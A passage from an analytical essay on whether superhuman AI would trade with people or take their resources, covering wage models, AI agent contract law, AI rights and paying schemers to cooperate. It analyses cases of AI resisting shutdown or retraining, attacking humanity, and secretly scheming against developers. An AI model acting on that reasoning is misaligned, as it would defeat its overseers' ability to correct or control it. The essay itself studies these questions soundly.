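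### The cost of staying alive

An hour of B's work yields 6 Y, so B can offer at most 6 Y for the energy it needs to stay alive for that hour. Suppose A could use the same energy to make 12 Y. A will then offer up to 12 Y for it, which B can't match. B would still gain from trading, but not enough to buy the energy it needs to survive.

The result depends on how efficiently A uses energy. If A needed four times as much energy for each Y, the energy B needs for upkeep would let A make only 3 Y, so B could outbid A and keep almost half of what it earned. The result also depends on whether energy is what limits A. If A has more energy than its chips can use, it has no reason to bid for B's share. Noah Smith's conclusion relies on this condition, so it depends heavily on facts about chips and power stations that comparative advantage doesn't supply. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*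 similarly objects that Smith's model rests on simplifying assumptions that break down in a world of very powerful AI.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight, in answer to people who think that AI systems far more capable than humans would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. An AI that surrounded the Sun with energy collectors would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it.

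Humanity could offer to pay for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault values a biscuit at more than $77, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, the AI would have to gain more from what people did with the sunlight than from using the sunlight directly, which Yudkowsky thinks would be odd. He adds that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that both parties continue to exist, but it isn't always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* defends him on this point.

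Yudkowsky's reasoning is sound, but his example describes an AI that can use all the sunlight, doesn't care about people and isn't bound by any law. If any of those conditions doesn't hold, people might keep their sunlight without having to offer anything in exchange.

### What the models of wages assume

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what people would earn if computers could do any kind of work, including physical work, given enough computing power. He assumes that computing power grows without limit and that everyone earns what their work adds to output. He calls a task a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, which may be true of producing energy. Other tasks, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, are supplementary.

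In the model, the amount of human labour stays the same while computing power keeps growing. If only people delivered goods, a shortage of deliveries would eventually hold back everything else, so it would be worth using some computers for deliveries. Computers end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task, instead of specialising in some and leaving the rest to people, as Ricardo's theory of trade might suggest. From then on, an hour of someone's work on such a task is worth the computing power it saves.

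Suppose a unit of computing power adds $2 to output and it takes 50 units to replace a worker for a day. The worker earns $100 a day, and this doesn't rise as computing power grows. A hundred such workers do as much as 5,000 units. They receive half of all income when the economy has 5,000 units of computing power, but only 1 percent when it has 495,000. People who do supplementary work that computers have not taken over earn less than it would cost to replace them.

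Noah Smith argues that the opportunity cost of using AI will rise without limit as AI becomes more abundant, because a richer society will want more of it. Restrepo's model contradicts this. In the model, the value of a unit of computing power eventually settles at a constant level, and if a shortage of computing power limits automation, the value falls on the way there.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If a small, representative group of them moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as much per head as workers did before AI. But a competitive economy already arranges production to maximize output, so the move can't raise the total. The group must therefore have been adding at least that much to output before they moved, and their pay must have been at least as high as it was before AI.

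This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if the zone also has to compete with the AI economy for another resource. If that resource is energy, the people in the zone may be in B's position.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" because Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated. They also doubt that people would keep earning what their work adds to output if the owners of AI firms gained overwhelming political power.

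In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), the effect of automation on wages depends heavily on whether the comparison starts before automation or partway through it. Production requires many complementary tasks, and machines can do all those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. Automation at first raises wages, because the human tasks become more valuable as machines do more of everything else. But people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, until their work is no longer scarce. Once machines can do everything, a worker earns only as much as a machine that does the same work. Without other technological progress, this is the same wage as before any automation.

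In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 percent. Workers could therefore earn far less than they do now even if, as Restrepo concludes, they earn no less than they would in an economy without machines.

Wages can keep growing if people save and invest fast enough to keep up with automation, because each additional machine makes the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh simulate this under four assumptions.

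| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Most disappear quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

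The outlook is worse if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh find that wages then eventually fall to the return on capital, even if machines never quite take over every task. Suppose that mineral owners receive a tenth of all income and that machines, which can do any job, do 1,023 times as much work as people. The same minerals are then spread over 1,024 times as much work as people could do alone. By Korinek and Suh's formula, this halves the wage compared with an economy without machines (1,024^−0.1 = 0.5) and multiplies the mineral owners' income by 512 (1,024^0.9).

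In that economy, people who owned minerals would be very rich, and people with only their labour to sell would be poor. Restrepo also expects the combined income from wages and scarce resources to rise, and remarks that people own these resources just as they own their labour. But people would receive the resource income only if they kept their property, and a wage model can't show that they would.

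Some papers question whether machines will take over all essential work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) observes that tasks people find easy, such as moving around and handling objects, often need enormous computing power. If computing power is scarce enough relative to those needs, people could go on doing physical work for a long time and keep a share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having humans check AI's work, so people would still be valuable for verifying that work, setting goals and accepting liability. This is plausible while AI makes mistakes that only people can catch, but AI might learn to do the checking too.

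Buyers may also want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power could replace athletes, because human struggle is part of what makes sport valuable. Korinek and Suh show that reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. These jobs depend on customers or lawmakers who care that a human does them. An AI spending money on its own goals might not care whether a human does them.

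AI may also take longer to replace people than its capabilities alone would suggest. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of visual tasks that computers could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if automation became 50 percent cheaper every year. This is direct evidence that replacing people can cost more than paying them, but it covers only computer vision, and AI has improved a lot since 2024.

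### Hiring ants

All these models assume that AI systems or their owners would pay for human work. Skeptics often say that we don't trade with ants. One reply is that even a vastly superior AI would have opportunity costs, so it might find some exchange with us useful. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this reply.

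Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that ants could do useful work for us, contrary to what the saying "we don't trade with ants" implies. They could clean inside pipes and on the outside of tall buildings, drive off other insects and carry glue into cracks. We can't get this work by force, since overpowering a colony yields only its soil and food scraps.

A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 a day would attract them away from foraging. For that, they could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which she estimates at less than 50 grams a day. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States.

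Grace therefore thinks we don't trade with ants mainly because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell ants what we want or that we would give them something in return, and they may lack the concepts and memory to keep a bargain. AI systems will be able to talk to us. They might have many ideas that we couldn't follow, but a useful deal can be very simple. For example, people and ants would both gain if ants understood that leaving a house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden.

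Grace's prices are guesses, and they leave out the cost of managing the workforce. Cafeteria owners might not want ants on the floor, and a colony that left in exchange for honey might come back for more. Even so, she makes a good case that weak creatures can have something worth buying. Her argument is weaker for people, because ants can do things that we can't, whereas she accepts that AI will probably at some point do everything that people do. She concedes that we would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us.

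### Animals that understand us

Critics of Grace's argument point to animals that understand some of what people want. A dog learns that sitting earns a biscuit, and a horse learns to respond to the reins. The biscuit may count as exchange, but the owner also decides where the dog lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies. People who wanted animals to herd sheep bred wolves into dogs rather than trading with wolves. Beekeepers take honey from their hives and replace it with cheap syrup.

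Being able to communicate isn't enough to ensure trade among humans either. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved and could have offered them wages, but chose to use force.

An AI might not want people even as servants. Breeding a better dog takes many generations, but a capable AI could design a machine for exactly the work it needed. A person has to eat and sleep, needs instructions, and might quit or sabotage the job. In the earlier example, three hours of B's work saved the improved A about 3.6 seconds, and instructing B could easily take A longer than that. If an AI could build a machine that did the same work with less energy than a person, buying human labour would be cheaper only until it had built enough of them.

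The comparison with animals also has limits. People own land, run courts and organise armies, which dogs never did. People also build today's AI systems and run the power stations and factories those systems depend on, whereas early wolves had no such control over the people who tamed them.

Colonial North America is a closer comparison, because both sides could bargain and both could fight. Yudkowsky mentions it to show that comparative advantage didn't guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land. Colonists bought furs and deerskins on a large scale, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, shell beads made by Native Americans, as money. They bought some land and took a great deal by driving people off it. Colonists needed skilled hunters who were willing to supply furs, but they could farm land without the help of its former owners.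 People would similarly be safer selling an AI something that required their cooperation than holding something it could use without them.

### Whether conquest would cost more than trade

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AI systems would lose less through trade and law than through conquest. One familiar reason is that fighting uses up resources and is risky. There may also be many AI systems with different goals, and they would need a way to settle disputes among themselves. If they relied on the same property law as people, an AI that seized people's property would weaken the rules that protected its own.

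Killing a weaker group isn't always easier than trading with it. Exterminating mosquitoes, for example, would be very difficult for humans and could harm other species. If mosquitoes could keep an agreement, giving them stored blood in return for not biting anyone might be easier. Better technology would make extermination easier, but it would also make the blood easier to supply, so growing human power wouldn't necessarily favour extermination.

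Critics reply that people use a great deal of land, water and energy that an AI might want. An AI would make the effort to remove people once and could use those resources from then on, as A could if it seized B's orchard. Barnett's side can answer that the AI would also have to weigh the risk of failure and the value of everything people would have supplied. Both are large while AI systems depend on human workers, but would shrink if machines learned to run and repair the whole economy.

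AI systems might also follow the law among themselves without extending it to people, much as European states made treaties with one another while seizing land overseas. A weaker AI might object to excluding people because it could be excluded next, but it might also accept a share of what the others took. Rules that powerful parties use to protect themselves from one another protect everyone else only if those parties can't easily agree on whom to exclude.

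Agreement is harder if either side expects its position to worsen. Today people can switch AI systems off and AI systems can't run the economy alone, so both sides have a good deal to lose from a fight. But if people expected to become much weaker, they would have to rely on promises that a stronger AI could later break, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes. AI systems that expected people to shut them down or retrain them would have little reason to wait for the benefits of trade. Some writers therefore propose giving AI systems legal rights, so that they would have something to lose by breaking the law.

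## Property, contracts and deals for AI systems

Under present law, an AI system can transact for a principal but owns nothing and cannot be a party to a contract, so giving AI legal rights would be a sharp break. Idaho and Utah have also passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

### Whom an agent's deal binds

An agent's deal normally binds whoever is using the agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human has looked at the terms. The act's official comments treat a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act on their own, and left that case to the courts.

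Companies have had little success blaming their programs. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The passenger claimed that the airline had misled him rather than broken a contract, but the tribunal's reasoning fits the view that a program is a tool.

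It is hard to say what should happen when an agent agrees to something its principal never wanted. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that a human agent binds the principal only when acting within the authority that the principal gave or appeared to give. A buyer whose employer told her to spend at most $500 on a desk clearly exceeds her authority if she spends $800. But people are starting to give AI agents instructions as open as "go make $1 million", and almost any purchase might fall within those. Few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, so the other party might have nobody to sue.

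The United Nations trade-law commission's 2024 model law on automated contracting attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The model law has no force until a country adopts it. Under its rules, the other side cannot rely on an action that the user had no reason to expect, if the other side knew or should have known this. For example, if a car dealer's automated agent offers a new car for $1, a customer who realises the price is a mistake can't insist on buying the car at that price.

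### How agents pay

Ordinary online services are designed for human customers. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2024) follows an imaginary entrepreneur who wants to sell software. To register a web address, he has to open an account, enter his card details and confirm his identity with a code from his phone, and almost every other service he uses requires something similar. An agent would get stuck at many of these steps. Both authors work at Fewsats, a payments start-up, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but people who have tried to automate a checkout will recognise it.

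In 2025, companies introduced several protocols for payments by AI agents. With OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, the shopper approves a purchase inside ChatGPT, and the shop receives a payment token that only it can use, up to a set amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the user sign a digital mandate, such as permission to buy running shoes for under $120, which a bank can check if someone disputes the purchase. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds a signature to an agent's requests so that shops can tell the agent from a malicious bot. Coinbase's x402 is for small payments between programs. A website responds to a request with a price, and the agent pays from a digital wallet, usually in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, then repeats the request with proof of payment.

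The first three lead back to a person or a company with an account. x402 doesn't have to, because whoever holds the key to a wallet can spend the money in it. An AI system that held the only copy of a key would control money it did not legally own. This would be a weak kind of property, since whoever ran the system could switch it off or search its files for the key.

### Institutions for a market of agents

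Hadfield and Koh think payment systems are only a small part of what agents would need. They argue that voluntary trade presupposes the law of property, contract and agency. That claim is too strong for hand-to-hand swaps, and Radford's prisoners traded extensively without contract law. It's more plausible for a market in which software acts for strangers and one side often delivers weeks before the other pays.

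Trade depends first on identity, because nobody can sue or avoid a trader they can't identify. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is partly a legal invention. By the fourth century BCE the Qin state in China was imposing surnames on its people so that it could tax and conscript them. In Athens, a man had to register as a citizen before he could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Firms today must register before they can sue or be sued, but AI agents have no equivalent system.

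The law could make a registered agent accountable in two ways. It could require a named person or company to answer for everything the agent does, which brings back the problem of actions nobody could foresee. Or it could treat the agent as a legal person, like a corporation. Courts would then need something to seize, so the agent would have to hold assets in its own name. Unless the law set a minimum for those assets, a speculator could give an agent $1,000, let it run up debts of $1 million, and lose only the $1,000.

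Records raise a similar difficulty. A permanent blacklist would deter cheats, but it would also shut out an agent that broke one contract by accident. Reputation may not work at all if agents can erase their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which cooperation among traders who can do so always breaks down when they live for a long time, but sometimes survives when they live for a moderate time. They also suggest licensing agents for work in fields such as law and finance, or allowing them to deal only on approved platforms. All of this assumes the institutional view, that somebody else has to build the registers, records and courts even if the agents are excellent at finding gains.

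*Virtual Agent Economies* (Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) classifies economies of AI agents by whether they emerge unplanned or people build them intentionally, and by how separate they are from the human economy. A market whose tokens nobody can exchange for dollars is almost sealed off, while agents that shop with their users' cards are fully inside the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect the present course to produce an agent economy that is unplanned and open to the human economy, and they would prefer one that people have designed and can steer.

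A barrier between the two economies would limit the damage from a crash among agents. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes and which automated trading probably made worse. But a sealed market is of little use to people, since an agent that can't spend money outside it can't buy anyone a train ticket. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving each user's agent the same budget to bid for scarce resources, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. That would remove differences in wealth but not in skill. In Project Deal, every agent had $100, and the stronger model still got better prices.

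Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned economy to grow out of human institutions as people connect agents to existing shops, banks and stock exchanges. Calling this economy "emergent" makes it sound like the natural-law view, but we could learn little from it about what agents would do where there were no banks.

### A game in which both sides strike first

These proposals are mainly for agents that act for somebody else. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) instead consider AI systems that can plan strategically and pursue their own goals, at least partly against their makers' wishes. They assume these systems are "moderately powerful", meaning that they could either win or lose a conflict with humanity.

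Salib and Goldstein argue that current law would push humans and AIs into such a conflict. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The owner therefore wants to shut it down or retrain it, and the law allows this. Either would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Since the police and the government would take the owner's side, it also has a reason to disable people in general. In the model, an "attack" is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown.

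| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. As in the merchants' prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both end up with 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects its owner to delete it. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help. Humans would still make the AI work mostly for them, but they would treat it somewhat better, so that obeying gave the AI perhaps 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight, since fighting would get it 1,000.

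This peace depends on the exact numbers. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone and get 3,000, but the AI would then attack. Salib and Goldstein add that whatever such a right gives the AI comes out of what humans would otherwise have. The AI would therefore doubt that humans would respect the right for long.

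### How contracts change the payoffs

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Without a court, this deal has the same payoffs as the merchants' monthly shipments, so each side gains 3 if both deliver but could gain 5 by cheating. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and costs, both sides get 2 in the model, so each does better to deliver.

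No court could enforce a promise not to attack, since a successful attack might destroy the courts. Contracts help indirectly, by making peace more valuable. A one-sided attack gains the attacker 5,000 once, while a deal gains each side only 3 but can be repeated, so after 1,667 deals each has 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then rather trade than attack.

Discounting, which their model leaves out, limits the total value of even an endless series of deals. They are therefore wrong that it would only raise the number of deals needed. With a discount factor of *d* from one deal to the next, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the threshold of 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.99 the whole series is worth 300. To reach the threshold, an AI that makes one deal a day must value a gain next year at no less than about 80 percent of the same gain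 today, and an AI that makes one deal a week must value it at no less than about 97 percent. The argument therefore works only if trade is either very frequent or large compared with what an attack would bring.

In another respect, the model may understate the case for peace. Each side got 3,000 in the first game from being left alone, and would presumably keep this while trading, so trade would have to add only 2,000 to match the 5,000 from conquest. But that 5,000 has to include everything that captured factories and power stations would ever produce. If it doesn't, patience makes both conquest and trade more attractive, as it did with B's orchard.

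Even when trade is worth more than conquest, peace isn't certain. An AI that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking first and nothing by waiting to trade, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together, but each will go after something smaller if he doubts that the others will stay. They think law can give each side confidence that the other will cooperate. If people granted AI systems rights before the systems were dangerous, they would show that they meant to cooperate, because they would be giving up some of the value they could have extracted.

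This is in tension with their argument that granting rights early is fairly safe because people would unite to override those rights if AI systems did something terrible. An AI could reasonably infer that its rights would last only as long as people felt secure, and the easier the rights are to withdraw, the less they reassure it.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people who needed one another's goods or stood to profit from peace, so they are weaker evidence about an AI that expects to need people less each year. Trade also does not always prevent war among people, as Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went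 to war in 1914.

Salib and Goldstein assume, like Mises, that any rational agent will trade once it can see that trade benefits it and can rely on the other side. But they don't think this will produce the rules that trade needs. They reject the possibility that AI rights will emerge on their own because both sides would gain from them, much as neighbours in small communities often settle disputes without the law. They argue that judges won't ignore written law on game-theoretic grounds, and that companies won't give obsolete systems bank accounts unless they have to.

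### An AI too strong for the court

Contracts stop protecting people once an AI can defeat humanity with almost no loss to itself and gains nothing from people's work. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say that with such an AI "we are dead either way". They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do this, partly because people could destroy things it wanted, such as the factories that make advanced chips. But they accept that people would have little to sell if AI systems were short of the same energy that people need to live.

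Rights could also help an AI reach the point where it no longer needs to cooperate, because a moderately powerful system could save its earnings, buy computing power and improve itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. These would forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, invest in weapons or buy political influence, and would require them to disclose how they used their computing power. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems any general right to privacy, or to improve or copy themselves.

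These duties would be hard to enforce because such an AI would most want to be paid in computing power, which it would also need to become more dangerous. Regulators would have to check what it did with every large purchase. Strict enough rules might prevent the danger, but they would also reduce what the AI gained from having rights, and so what it had to lose.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. They argue that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would attack as soon as it could, so in the worst case rights only delay an inevitable war. This argument depends on the first table being right. If people could keep such a system under control, or if it preferred to leave them alone as long as they left it alone, war would not be inevitable, and rights might create a danger by making the AI richer. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge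 that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

People could also lose control without any attack. They might sell land, mines and power stations to AI systems one at a time, each for a good price, until they had only their labour left to sell. Salib and Goldstein note that trade in resources keeps the peace only until the resources are sold. After that, peace depends on whether human labour is still worth buying.

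Someone would also need a reason to build AI systems with rights. AXRP's *44* (2025), an interview with Salib, discusses whether companies could profit from them. A company that spends billions of dollars on a system will not want it to leave and keep its earnings. The law could let the company collect a share, but a larger share would leave the system with less to lose by rebelling.

It is also unclear who would hold the rights. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player and leave open how to count them. If a million copies of a model are running and one breaks a contract, a court has to decide whether the debt belongs to that copy, to all of them or to the model. If it belongs to that copy alone, the others could abandon the copy and its debt.

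### Paying an AI to cooperate

A developer could offer a particular AI a deal without waiting for the law to change. *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (Redwood Research, 2025), proposes such deals with schemers, which are AIs that secretly work against their developers. It describes a hypothetical company in March 2028 whose latest model has taken over nearly all its software engineering. The safety team is preparing for a more capable successor and can't tell whether the current model is scheming. If it is, the company might pay it to admit this and help keep its successors under control.

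Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Linkpost*, explains that timing matters because an AI that could take over the world would probably refuse a deal, while an earlier one might have no better option. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 2 percent chance of seizing everything and will otherwise get nothing. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept any certain share above 2 percent. If its chance of success were 60 percent, people would have to offer it more than 60 percent.

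The price also depends on how quickly the AI's wants are satisfied. A reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that an AI would accept a very small payment in return for safety if each further unit of resources mattered less to it. If the value it gets rises only with the square root of its share, a guaranteed 0.04 percent is worth as much to it as a 2 percent chance of everything (√0.0004 = 0.02). But nobody yet knows what a scheming AI would want, and people could not make a deal with one that wanted something they should never provide, such as a weapon.

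The AI also has to believe that it will receive what it was promised. If it thinks the chance is only even, the necessary shares in the example rise from 2 to 4 percent and from 0.04 to 0.16 percent. It has good reason to doubt the promise, because it can't sue and the company controls almost everything it reads. Companies also often test models with invented situations, so a generous offer could be a test. And the AI would have to admit its aims, giving up its main protection, before it received anything. The commenter suggests letting the AI consider the offer in a space it can verify is private, since it might be afraid even to think about confessing where the company could see.

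One remedy would be for the company to promise the money to a human trustee, who could sue on the AI's behalf. Lukas Finnveden proposed another in *Being honest with AIs* (2025). A company would adopt a fixed phrase and use it only in statements to AI systems that it meant to be true, never in a deceptive test. The phrase would work only if models learned that the company had kept this rule, and they would learn that mostly from data the company had chosen. Public records and outside auditors would make it easier to believe that the company had kept the rule.

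*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* instead recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon and check, such as an hour of computing time for an hour of honest safety work, over deals that promise the AI a share of humanity's wealth in 2060. These smaller deals don't require the AI to trust people for decades. But people can't get much from the AI this way, because an AI that gives up its only chance of power does so permanently and will probably want something lasting in return.

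These offers rely more heavily on the natural-law view than the other proposals do. They assume that an AI with quite alien goals will recognise a better offer and take it, although no court will enforce it and no custom supports it. But the people making the offer could delete the AI, and only they could guarantee the terms. The AI might understand the gains and still refuse because it didn't trust those people to keep their word.
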